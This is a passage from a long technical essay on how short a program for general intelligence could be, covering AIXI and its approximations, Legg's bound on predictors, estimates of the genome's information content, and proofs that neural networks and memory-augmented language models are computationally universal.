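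Under these conditions, AIXItl comes close to meeting the test for the hardware claim. Someone who received a computer of unlimited size and speed tomorrow could write it from a published description. The hardware claim is therefore defensible for imaginary computers. On any computer that people could build, AIXItl's exponential computation time makes it useless, so the claim would need a different control.

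AIXItl has a short description because it tries every candidate program. Any skill it has comes from the program that wins the vote, which may be long and full of specialised methods. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an online post that its author describes as exploratory and unconfident, calls general intelligence compact if it does not consist of many narrow problem-solvers joined together. By that standard, AIXI and its approximations are not compact, even if their Kolmogorov complexity looks low.

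### Approximations that people have run

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI and tested it on nine small problems. They replaced the sum over all programs with a mixture of simple models that predict the next bit from at most the last 96 bits. To plan each action, the agent sampled 500 possible futures at random, because a full calculation was infeasible. In tic-tac-toe, with nine actions and 19,683 possible observations, looking nine moves ahead would involve more than 10⁴⁷ combinations.

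In one problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives 10, and listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safer has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If listening again gives the same answer, the tiger's position is about 97 per cent certain and the expected value rises to about 6.7. A good player therefore listens more than once, but the agent starts without knowing the rules or the numbers.

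The other problems included mazes, tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moves at random, a three-card version of poker, and Pacman with only a limited view of the maze. The agent matched or beat two rival learning programs on every problem. Someone who knew the rules could easily calculate the best strategy for most of these problems, but the agent had to learn both the rules and a good strategy from experience alone. It ran on an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory.

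Veness and colleagues got the agent to run by giving up AIXI's universality. A model that looks back only 96 bits cannot learn Turing's sequence 001011011101111…, because once a run of 1s exceeds 96 digits, the last 96 bits are all 1s and don't show how long the run has been. In Pacman, each cycle takes 26 bits, so 96 bits cover fewer than four cycles. The experiment is good evidence that AIXI's two parts, weighted prediction and planning, work well together, but weak evidence that a simple learner can acquire general intelligence.

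In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind tried to preserve the universality by training neural networks, systems of artificial neurons whose connections change during training. They ran programs of limited length and running time on universal machines and trained networks to predict the output. After training, a network adapts to a new sequence only through what it has read so far, like Altman's ideal model. In principle, a perfect network trained on enough of this data would behave like Solomonoff's method. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that the data can teach networks universal prediction strategies. The search through programs, which takes a lot of computation, then happens once, during training, although training isn't guaranteed to find the ideal predictor.

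How much a small imperfection matters is the subject of later work. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor that falls short of the ideal by at most η bits in total on its training distribution. On average over that distribution, its squared prediction errors add up to no more than 0.69 × η above those of the ideal predictor. On a single environment μ, the bound is much worse:

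O(K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ))

Li and Teng show that this bound is tight for infinitely many environments. Suppose the ideal predictor gives some opening passage a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. A faulty predictor could match the ideal one except that it guesses at random for the million digits after that passage. Its shortfall would be only about 0.001 bits, because the passage almost never occurs in training. But in an environment that always starts with this passage, the faulty predictor would be useless for those million digits.

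A network could therefore do very well on tests that average over many tasks and still fail badly on rare ones. Li and Teng propose including more of the important rare tasks in the training data, which requires knowing in advance which tasks matter. If a family of tasks makes up 1 per cent of that data, the extra error grows with 100 × η, however rare the family would otherwise be.

### A bad choice of machine

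All these methods weigh programs by their length on some universal machine, and the choice of machine can introduce a bias. This bias is fairly harmless for the exact Solomonoff predictor, because the invariance theorem limits the number of extra mistakes to a constant. Trained approximations are more sensitive to the choice of machine. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits, Li and Teng's bound on the average error includes a term 4^c × η, where 4^c is about a trillion for c = 20.

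No such limit exists for AIXI. Leike and Hutter show how to make it follow almost any fixed rule of behaviour. They take a computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but stops all rewards forever at the first deviation. They then choose a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it starts with most of the weight.

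AIXI never finds out that the threat is empty, because while it follows the policy, the threatening environment and the normal ones produce the same observations and their weights don't change. A single deviation would show that the threat is empty, but it looks too dangerous to try. If the normal environments hold about ε of the total weight, the expected value of deviating is less than ε, where 1 is the highest possible value. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the policy's expected value is above ε. In a game with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted digit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that is right only a third of the time, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time.

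The bad machine need not differ much from an ordinary one. With ε = 0.01, any program for the ordinary machine runs on the bad one if about 7 bits are added to it. Measuring the size of the control's rule table was enough to detect the machine with a billion-bit program for intelligence built in. It would not detect this one, because "do nothing" has a very short description, so even a small control can prevent its agent from learning.

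The result also undermines the Legg-Hutter measure. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. A different machine can make AIXI follow a policy so poor that it scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter now conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a chosen machine, though in 2003 Hutter expected it to be universally optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that keeps AIXItl from taking any action.

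Excluding such machines as unnatural would require a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard. However, Leike and Hutter designed their machines to cause trouble, and did not show that a machine chosen for ordinary reasons would behave this way.

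A second reply is that the harm depends on the setting. An agent that looks only one step ahead predicts sequences well on any machine, since no threat about the future can influence it. In some classes of environments, no mistake is permanent, and a similar agent eventually acts optimally if it plans far enough ahead.

The most practical remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp deliberately takes actions that look worse under its weights, and its average performance over time approaches the best possible on any universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were real.

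However, exploration can be fatal. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it can predict are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet its standard by walking into a trap and then acting optimally inside it. Hutter had already described a similar problem with a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops for good, so it cannot learn from the mistake. He concluded that a robot in the real world cannot start from scratch. Its memory or its control must contain some knowledge of what to avoid before it has any experience.

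## How long the shortest program for intelligence might be

Any working example of intelligence gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for it. The usual example is the human genome, the DNA from which each person grows. It has about three billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds and so takes two bits, for a total of about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the content of an old compact disc.

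The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The genome is more than 16,000 times too short to store even one bit per synapse. It must contain rules for growing a brain that can learn, so it is closer to Turing's child machine than to an adult mind.

### Estimates from DNA

Much of the genome probably has no function. The mathematician Warren Smith points out in *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006) that a lungfish has about 30 times as much DNA as a person, and that a zebrafish has four times as much as a pufferfish, though the two have a similar number of genes. He estimates that the useful part of human DNA is about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

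In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen counts only the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, which is 250 million bits at two bits each. He assigns half of them to the brain "for the sake of argument", which leaves 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English. Nobody knows the right fraction. A larger problem, which Deutsch's argument from chimpanzee DNA shares, is that the calculation leaves out the information needed for everything a chimpanzee's brain can do. Nielsen concedes that the key to intelligence may lie in what the two species share, though he guesses that it doesn't.

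Smith's own estimate is much lower. He looks for the point between DNA and a finished person that takes the fewest bits to describe, and places it in the chemistry of the cell. In his view, the exact make-up of a protein doesn't matter, only which chemicals affect which others and how strongly. Someone who knew this for every chemical in a fertilised egg could in principle calculate how the body and brain would grow. His simpler model has 33,000 chemicals: one protein for each of 23,000 genes, and 10,000 others. He assumes that two other chemicals directly affect each one, and adds up three items:

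- 33,000 × log₂(33,000² / 2) bits to record which two
- 33,000 × 48 bits for the strengths of the effects
- 33,000 × 5 bits for the starting concentrations

His total is 2.4 million bits. In a second model, he also counts the many RNA fragments that a cell cuts and joins on the way from gene to protein, which gives 414,800 chemicals and 32.4 million bits. Human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98 per cent alike, so Smith divides both totals by 50 and gets 6 and 81 kilobytes. He thinks each figure could be wrong by a factor of four.

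The first item should be 0.96 million bits, but Smith gives 0.66 million, which is the result with natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2. Correcting this in both models gives about 7 and 93 kilobytes, well within his margin. The division by 50 affects the estimates far more. It assumes that a 2 per cent difference in DNA means a 2 per cent difference in the chemical network, and it turns a description of a whole human into a description of what to add to an ape. Without this division, the two models give 300 kilobytes and 4 megabytes, including the description of the body.

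Two other calculations in the same paper give totals in the low millions of bits. The computer scientist Eric Baum described each protein by its function. In one experiment, about one random protein in 10¹¹ could bind to a particular molecule, so picking out a protein with a given function takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. Multiplying this by 23,341 genes, then doubling it to allow for regulation, gives 1.7 million bits for the whole human. As Smith admits, this extrapolates from one experiment to every protein in the body.

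The other calculation again compares the human and chimpanzee genomes, which differ by 35 million single-letter changes and 5 million insertions or deletions. Smith allows ten bits for each change, most of which would record its position, and counts only the 2 per cent of changes that fall in functional DNA. This gives 8 million bits. Nielsen's figure is 16 times larger, mainly because he also counts changes in DNA without a function.

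| Estimate | What it describes | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | a human | 6 billion | 750 MB |
| Smith, useful DNA | a human | 100 million | 12.5 MB |
| Smith, cell chemistry | a human | 2.4 or 32.4 million | 300 KB or 4 MB |
| Baum, with Smith's numbers | a human | 1.7 million | 210 KB |
| Nielsen | human brain, given a chimpanzee's | 125 million | 16 MB |
| Smith, DNA changes | a human, given a chimpanzee | 8 million | 1 MB |
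| Smith, cell chemistry divided by 50 | human intelligence, given an unintelligent animal | 48,000 or 648,000 | 6 or 81 KB |

Only the first four rows apply to building a mind without starting from an ape. Karpathy guesses that a cognitive core would need about a billion parameters, which at eight bits each would take up slightly more space than the whole genome.

### What the genome leaves out

A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, so its length bounds the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of a person, given a living cell. In Smith's table of organisms, the smallest genome of a free-living bacterium has about 1.2 million bits, while a virus that infects bacteria needs only 10,772 because it uses its host's machinery. Some infectious strands of RNA have 500 bits, which are too few to specify a living thing without a host cell.

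A complete program would have to include the cell as well. The genome already describes most of the cell's proteins, and how they fold follows from the laws of physics, which should not take many bits to state. The program would also need the starting condition of the egg. Smith allows five bits per chemical for this, or 165,000 bits in his simpler model, but that covers only concentrations and leaves out where everything is. The missing part could be several times Smith's allowance without changing the first row of the table much, but it could easily far exceed an estimate of 6 kilobytes.

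The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers argued about this in 2010. Kurzweil had said in a talk that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, that roughly half of this concerns the brain, and that 25 million bytes correspond to a million lines of code. Myers replied on his blog that the genome codes for proteins and contains no design for a brain. He said the brain results from huge numbers of cells interacting with one another and their surroundings as they grow, which nobody could work out from the sequence alone. Kurzweil answered that he was using the genome only to set an upper limit on the information in the brain's initial design, and had never proposed to work out the brain from the sequence.

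Kurzweil is right on that narrow point, provided he adds the cell and the surroundings to his total, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs or whether anyone can understand it. But the comparison with a million lines of code suggests that a large software company could write the program, and Myers's objection does count against that. Programmers can read one part of their code and say what it does, whereas a stretch of DNA acts through chemistry that takes enormous computation to simulate. A short genome therefore doesn't imply that an equally short program could run at a useful speed.

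A newborn also knows very little. The psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to measure how much people take in. His subjects could guess 48 per cent of the words missing from a passage they had never seen, and 63 per cent if they had read it before. He inferred that reading had stored about 0.4 bits per word. From this and similar tests he estimated that an adult remembers about 10⁹ bits, the same as Turing's figure for the imitation game. Smith finds Landauer's methods faulty and prefers 10¹⁰. Either number is many times larger than Nielsen's 125 million. The genome is therefore evidence about the length of a program that can learn, which is what the learning claim needs, but not about the length of one that already behaves like an educated adult.

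A short program can still be hard to find. Smith estimates that between 2.8 × 10⁴² and 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ organisms have ever lived, leaving out viruses. If each had been a blind guess at a string of bits, the larger number would be enough to try every string of up to about 147 bits. The lowest estimate in the table is 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. Evolution could get that far only because it kept partial successes and built on them, with each organism's life as the test. Someone who knows only that a 6-kilobyte program exists has no partial successes to build on.

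### Growing a network from a smaller one

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice of one species, raised by mothers of another, still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. A worm with 302 neurons has more than enough DNA to list every connection between them, but a human has far too little, so the human genome has to encode compact rules for wiring instead. Zador calls this mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the *genomic bottleneck*, and suggests that it may help, because a short rule has no room for accidental details.

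*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on artificial neural networks. A large network does the task, and a much smaller one stands in for the genome. Each unit in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two units and produces the weight, or strength, of the connection between them, so running it once for every pair sets all the weights in the large network.

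To train the pair, Shuvaev and colleagues first trained the large network briefly on its task. They then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, which it could do only roughly, and used its output as the large network's new starting point. For handwritten digits they repeated this 500 times. These are some of the results for recognising images, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time:

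| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task reduced the score to chance, so the small network had captured more than the typical size of a weight. In one video game, the large network still started out playing almost perfectly after being compressed about 3,500-fold.

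The number of weights in a trained network can therefore be a very poor guide to how much information its skill requires. But the experiments are better evidence about instinct than about intelligence, because each small network encodes one narrow skill, as a spider's genome encodes web-building. On the photographs, the generated network began with a higher score than a random one but then learned no faster. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved from photographs to house numbers, however, the generated weights helped as much as a full copy of the trained ones, with 92 times fewer numbers to pass on.

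*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to working memory. The network reads a stream of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of 1s, for every n up to a limit N. Each time N rises by one, another copy of the same module is added and connected to the previous one. With 80 units per module, ordinary training has to set 6,400 new connecting weights for each added module. When a small network generates those weights instead, the number of values to train stays nearly constant as N grows. The system still solved the task up to N = 40 with weights generated this way.

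The description of the rule stays short while the memory grows, as with Choi's man with a scratchpad. But Hamidi and colleagues had to train a separate output layer for each n, and the 40 tasks are all versions of one problem.

### Legg's lower bound

Upper bounds from biology leave open whether a tiny program might be enough. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that a certain kind of universal learner cannot be tiny. The paper considers programs that read the digits of a sequence so far and guess the next one. A predictor *learns* a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. There is no limit on the time, memory or data it may use. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

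The proof builds a sequence to defeat any given predictor p. Ask p for its first guess and write down the opposite digit. Show p that digit, ask for the next guess, write down the opposite again, and continue forever:

ω₁ = 1 − p(nothing), ω₂ = 1 − p(ω₁), ω₃ = 1 − p(ω₁ω₂), …

For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the method produces 101010…, and the predictor is wrong every time.

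A program that prints ω needs only a copy of p and a short loop that flips each guess, so the complexity of ω is at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of the loop. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then the complexity of ω must be greater than n, because p doesn't learn ω. Therefore K(p) > n − c.

Letting the predictor p toss coins doesn't help much. The loop can estimate which digit p is less likely to guess and write that one, so p does no better than chance.

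The bound is nearly exact, because Legg also describes a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and guesses according to one that matches the digits so far. Some of these programs stop producing output, and the predictor can't determine which ones to wait for. Legg therefore builds in the number of programs that never stop producing output. Once that many have printed enough digits, the predictor can stop waiting for the rest. This number takes about n bits to store, which is nearly the whole length of the predictor. The extra complexity is thus information about which computations go on forever, similar to what Omega contains, and not information about the world.

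A second theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. For any consistent system of axioms and rules of proof, there is a value of n above which the system cannot prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such programs exist. Suppose it could prove this for some very large n. A short program could then go through all proofs in order until it found one, and print the predictor identified in it. This search program needs only the axioms, some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. It would therefore describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which the first theorem rules out. Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. He concludes that beyond some point the development of very general predictors has to become mainly experimental.

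The first theorem covers only predictors that a machine can run, so it doesn't contradict Solomonoff induction, which has a one-line definition and learns every computable sequence. A program that writes down the defeating sequence has to compute each of the predictor's guesses, and no program can compute the guesses of Solomonoff induction exactly. Any approximation that a machine can run has its own defeating sequence.

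The theorem also allows a short program to absorb large amounts of information. A predictor that looks for repetition can learn any repeating string, even one that repeats a sequence of a million coin tosses, although that sequence is far more complex than the predictor. The predictor gets the missing information from the digits it reads, and a short program could learn the street names of a town from its input in the same way.

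Legg's hard sequences are extremely slow to compute. He shows that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. To predict the digit after the first n, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the next digit from the first program that matches the digits so far. This takes up to about 4ⁿ⁺¹ steps, which is more than 10⁶⁰ for n = 100. The sequence that this predictor fails to learn takes even longer to compute, because the program that prints it has to run the predictor for every digit.

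### One method or many

A program can be short because it applies one method to everything, or because a short rule generates many different methods. Marvin Minsky thought that intelligence has no single principle and, in his "Society of Mind" theory, comes from many simple processes that differ greatly from one another. He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which take part in different mental activities.

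The genome limits how elaborate such a collection can be at birth. If 500 regions shared Nielsen's 125 million bits equally, each would have about 31 kilobytes for whatever is special about it, which is enough for a good deal of specialised machinery. This estimate alone therefore can't refute Minsky. With Smith's 81 kilobytes, each region would have only about 160 bytes to distinguish it from its counterpart in an animal, and most human abilities would have to come from shared principles or from learning.

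An experiment on ferrets supports the idea that different brain regions share principles. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's team reported redirecting signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a map of visual directions much like the one in the normal visual area, though less orderly, and the ferrets learned to respond to lights. Nielsen calls the evidence limited because the tests measured only very crude vision. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an online essay, adds that some blind people learn to navigate by echoes, mainly using "visual" regions. The essay proposes that nearly all mental skills are learned, and that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a few simple circuits are innate.

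*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* leans towards a longer program. An adult with damage to one particular brain region may lose the ability to tell faces apart and still recognise objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but nine-month-olds are better with human faces. The author takes this as evidence against a general method even for faces. However, a general learner that builds specialised skills from whatever it meets would show the same change, because babies see many more people than monkeys.

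A commenter on that post distinguishes three kinds of system: one that applies a single process to every task, one that creates a specialised process for each new kind of task, and one that has a fixed set of specialised processes and can do little else. The commenter places humans somewhere between the last two. The second kind fits the learning claim well. Its finite control could be short, while its working memory filled up with specialised methods. It would get better at learning new subjects without getting better at every subject it already knew.

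The post's other argument uses the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Zador makes a related point about learning, that every learner does badly on some kind of data. But most of the problems in such an average have no pattern, and a mind never has to solve them. Neither result addresses how much pattern the real world contains or whether one method can exploit it, and these questions remain open.

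### A mind for this world

Legg's bound has the same limitation. It applies to predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including those that no physical process could produce in the lifetime of the universe. If a mind needs to learn only regularities that nature can produce with a feasible amount of computation, the theorem sets almost no minimum length, because Legg's own short predictor can learn them. That predictor is far too slow to be practical, though, and a faster one will fail on sequences that take only slightly more computation than its own predictions.

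Such sequences are unlikely to turn up in the weather or the movements of the planets, which do not depend on what anyone predicts. They could come from an opponent who has a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts. A mind that competes with others may therefore need secrets, some randomness or the ability to change its methods, but it doesn't need to be able to learn every simple sequence.

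A few hundred bytes might be enough for a learner with unlimited time. For a learner as fast as a human brain, the genome gives an upper bound of roughly 750 megabytes, plus the cell, a normal upbringing, and the brain itself as the hardware. The extra length may explain the speed, since innate structure spares each child from repeating a search that took evolution hundreds of millions of years. Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever find a program for intelligence of a thousand lines or less, but he thinks researchers should work as if one existed. Storage for the initial program is not the obstacle, since a program the size of the genome would fit on any modern phone.

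## Neural networks as the finite control

In Altman's picture, the finite control is a language model whose weights no longer change. Such a model is usually a *transformer*, a neural network that reads text all at once and calculates which token is likely to come next. The text it can read at once has a maximum length, called the *context window*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, there are 10²⁰⁴⁸⁰ different full windows. Because this number is finite, and a model that always picks the most likely token responds to the same window in the same way every time, such a model is by itself a finite state machine. To be universal, it needs something that can grow. The universality proofs for neural networks differ mainly in what grows and how much time the growth takes.

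### Memory inside a number

In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself at each step, can be universal. The network has a fixed number of neurons and fixed weights, and it stores its memory in the digits of the numbers that the neurons hold.

A simplified version uses a stack, a pile of symbols where the machine can add or remove only the top one. The number 0.121 can stand for a stack with 1 on top, then 2, then 1. To put a 2 on top, the machine divides by ten and adds 0.2, which gives 0.2121. To remove it, the machine multiplies by ten and drops the whole part. Two stacks make a tape, one for the squares to the left of the head and the other for the rest, and moving the head transfers a digit between them. Each step of the imitated machine takes only a few operations, so there is hardly any slowdown if an exact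 operation on an arbitrarily long number counts as one step.

A recurrent network can store a stack in the digits of a number, but a standard 64-bit number keeps only about 16 decimal digits, so the stack would start to lose symbols after about 16. With fixed precision, a recurrent network can be reduced to a finite state machine. Chung and Siegelmann showed in 2021 that fixed precision is enough for universality if the network's internal state can grow during the run. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers can be universal if they have unlimited precision. In all of these proofs, the mathematicians choose the weights, so the results do not apply to already trained networks.

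### A language model as the processor

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an existing model and left its weights alone. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. He connected it to a dictionary, a memory that stores a string or a whole number under each name. One entry, called "op", holds the next prompt. A short piece of ordinary code repeats this cycle:

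1. Fetch the prompt stored under "op", and stop if it is the word "halt".
2. Wherever the prompt marks a name for lookup, put in the string stored under that name.
3. Send the prompt to the model.
4. Find the assignments in the model's reply, such as a new value for "op", and store them.

If this code were universal by itself, the proof would not establish anything about the model. Schuurmans therefore restricted it to operations that a finite state machine can do, namely matching simple patterns and adding or subtracting one. A finite state machine cannot handle lookups nested to arbitrary depth, so his prompts nest them only two deep.

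The prompts make the system simulate the 15-state, 2-symbol universal machine of Neary and Woods. Each state has its own prompt, lettered A to O. A dictionary stores the symbol on each tape square under the square's number, and the entry "i" holds the number of the square under the head. A typical prompt gives a default reply, then a different reply to use if the scanned symbol is 1. Worked examples of such conditions come before these instructions.

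Suppose the machine is in state A and scans square 42, which contains a 1. One cycle looks like this:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Lookup | The code replaces "i" with 42, and then square 42 with its symbol, 1 |
| Prompt to the model | Default: write 0, move right, go to B. If 1 equals 1: write 1, move right, go to A |
| Model's reply | Write 1, move right, go to A |
| Storage | Square 42 holds 1, "i" becomes 43, and "op" holds prompt A |

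All the model has to do is recognise that 1 equals 1 and copy out the matching reply.

The prompt depends only on the state and the scanned symbol, however long the tape gets, so a finite number of tests can cover every possible step. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 to test. The model answered all 29 correctly. Schuurmans had set it to choose the most likely token every time, so it should repeat those answers in a computation of any length.

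Each step of the imitated machine takes one call to the model. The 15-state machine has the t⁶ slowdown of the smallest machines, so a thousand-step program would take about 32 billion years at one call a second, ignoring constant factors.

The model's behaviour was also brittle. The method did not work with every model Schuurmans tried, and he had to keep the prompts very terse. He couldn't get reliable answers to conditions of the form "if, then, otherwise", so his prompts give a default and an exception instead. A universal machine with 6 states and 4 symbols was harder, because each state needs three conditions.

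### Text as the tape

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) consider the earlier result weaker because the parsing code does some of the computation. The dictionary also helps by finding square 42 from its number, so the model never has to search for it. Their construction has no dictionary, and its only memory is a string of symbols that can be much longer than the context window. At each step the model reads the next two symbols and adds its output to the end of the string.

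This arrangement is a *lag system*, a relative of the 2-tag systems behind Minsky's small machine. It reads the first two symbols, appends what the matching rule specifies, and deletes only the first. A lag system only moves forward through its string, so to simulate a Turing machine, whose head can move either way, it treats the string as a rotating ring.

In the following example, a capital letter marks the position of the head. If the second of the two letters is a capital, the system appends the first letter as a capital. If the first is a capital, it appends that letter in lower case. Otherwise it appends the first letter unchanged.

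| Steps taken | String | Letters read | Letter appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a b C d | a b | a |
| 1 | b C d a | b C | B |
| 2 | C d a B | C d | c |
| 3 | d a B c | | |

The mark has moved left, from c to b. Moving it right is much harder because the system reads a letter only with its right-hand neighbour. The system has to send several signals around the ring at different speeds until one reaches the correct position. With n symbols in the ring, a full simulated move left takes 2n steps, while a move right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For n = 100, that is 200 steps left and 980,400 right.

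Imitating the 15-state machine this way takes 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues put all the rules into a fixed prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that it applied each one correctly. Only 16 of the rules append two symbols instead of one. Without those 16, the string could never grow longer than the input, and the system would be a linear bounded automaton, which is not universal.

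Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each word from the three before it, can simulate any Turing machine under the same arrangement, so the large model is not essential.

A language model's output normally goes directly after the text it has just read, but here it goes to the end of a string, which the model may not reach for a long time. Something outside the model has to move the window and append each output to the string. *Position* (2026) argues that the universality of transformers relies heavily on such *context management*, the rules for what goes into the window at each step.

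### A longer window

Another option is to let the window grow. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the transformer's size and numerical precision fixed. It proves that with a window of s tokens, where s is at least the length of the input, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in SPACE[s], those that a Turing machine can solve with about s cells.

A Turing machine can imitate the transformer by keeping the last s tokens on its tape and using about as much space again for calculation. The transformer can also imitate a Turing machine by writing tokens. It can't change a token it has already written, so to update one cell it writes out the whole tape again. A computation of t steps on a tape of s cells therefore takes about t × s tokens. A million steps with 1,000 cells would take about a billion tokens, or 116 days at 100 tokens a second.

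*Position* objects that if a longer input requires a longer window or higher precision, a proof of this general kind describes a family of systems, one for each input length, rather than a single universal system. Choi's adding circuits are such a family. A real model's window has a fixed length.

The objection is stronger against proofs that increase the precision or the number of weights than against this one. A Turing machine also needs more tape for a longer computation, and nobody considers it a different machine as a result. But Turing assumed that a person calculating can observe only a limited number of squares at once, whereas a transformer with a longer window reads more at every step. Both of Schuurmans's constructions fit Turing's analysis better, because the model reads only a short text of bounded length at each step.

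### Loops and written-out reasoning

A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a single pass allows only as many successive stages of calculation as there are layers. A long chain of dependent steps requires more passes.

In 2023, Giannou and colleagues showed how a transformer can run programs when it is put in a loop, with the output of the last layer fed back into the first. They set the weights by hand so that the input works like a computer's memory, with a program, data and a scratch area. Thirteen layers are enough to execute one instruction per pass, and the program can change while the weights stay the same. A larger memory requires a longer input and slightly wider vectors to hold the longer addresses, so the network is fixed only for a given memory size.

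Written-out reasoning, or *chain of thought*, gets the extra passes from ordinary text. Each token the model writes records a result and gives the model another pass in which to use it, so the text provides both working memory and time. Transformers that must answer at once can compute only what certain shallow circuits can, and most theorists believe that these circuits cannot solve some simple step-by-step problems. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that if the number of written steps may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve in polynomial time. Their proof lets the model's numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the length.

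A loop keeps its intermediate results as vectors, which can carry more information than a token, but its memory usually has a fixed length. Writing out the steps lengthens the memory, but each step must be reduced to a single token.

### A control that never reads an address

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, point out that many universality proofs keep the unlimited part of the computation in the precision of a number or in an address, so the control has to handle finer numbers or longer addresses as the memory grows. Their machine avoids this with a control that has finitely many states and moves several counters, called clocks, but cannot read their values. The control can only retrieve what it recorded the last time a clock showed its present value.

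That record serves as the symbol on a tape square. If the control moves a clock forward ten values and then back ten, it returns to the record it wrote at the starting square, without having to track square numbers. He and Wu prove that a control with C unlimited clocks can match a Turing machine with C tapes step for step, with no slowdown. They converted 60 randomly chosen Turing machines into such controls, and the results agreed with a direct simulation in all 1,200 test runs.

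A physical clock eventually repeats. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions, all turning together, give 2,310 distinct readings from 28 units. Beyond that range, the control can receive the same reading at two different moments, much as a computer with a fixed memory can run out of room. The designer can then install larger rings without changing the control.

The table compares these constructions. In the last column, t is the number of steps the imitated machine takes, s is its number of cells, and n is the current length of the string.

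| Construction | Fixed | Grows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag's network | neurons and weights | digits in each number | about t steps, with exact arithmetic |
| Schuurmans, with a dictionary | weights, prompts and parsing code | dictionary and its addresses | t calls to the model |
| Schuurmans and colleagues, without one | weights, prompt and window | string outside the window | 2n calls per move left, about n³ per move right |
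| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | weights and precision | context window | about t × s tokens |
| Giannou and colleagues' loop | number of layers | input, and slightly the width of its vectors | one pass per instruction |
| He and Wu | control | range of the clocks, and records | t steps |

### Who supplies the rules

An obvious complaint about Schuurmans's constructions is that the model only executes a small rule table that someone else supplied. The table for the 15-state machine has 30 entries of about six bits each, or 22 bytes. A few lines of ordinary code could execute it faster than a 540-billion-parameter model. The simulation uses nothing the model has learned about the world.

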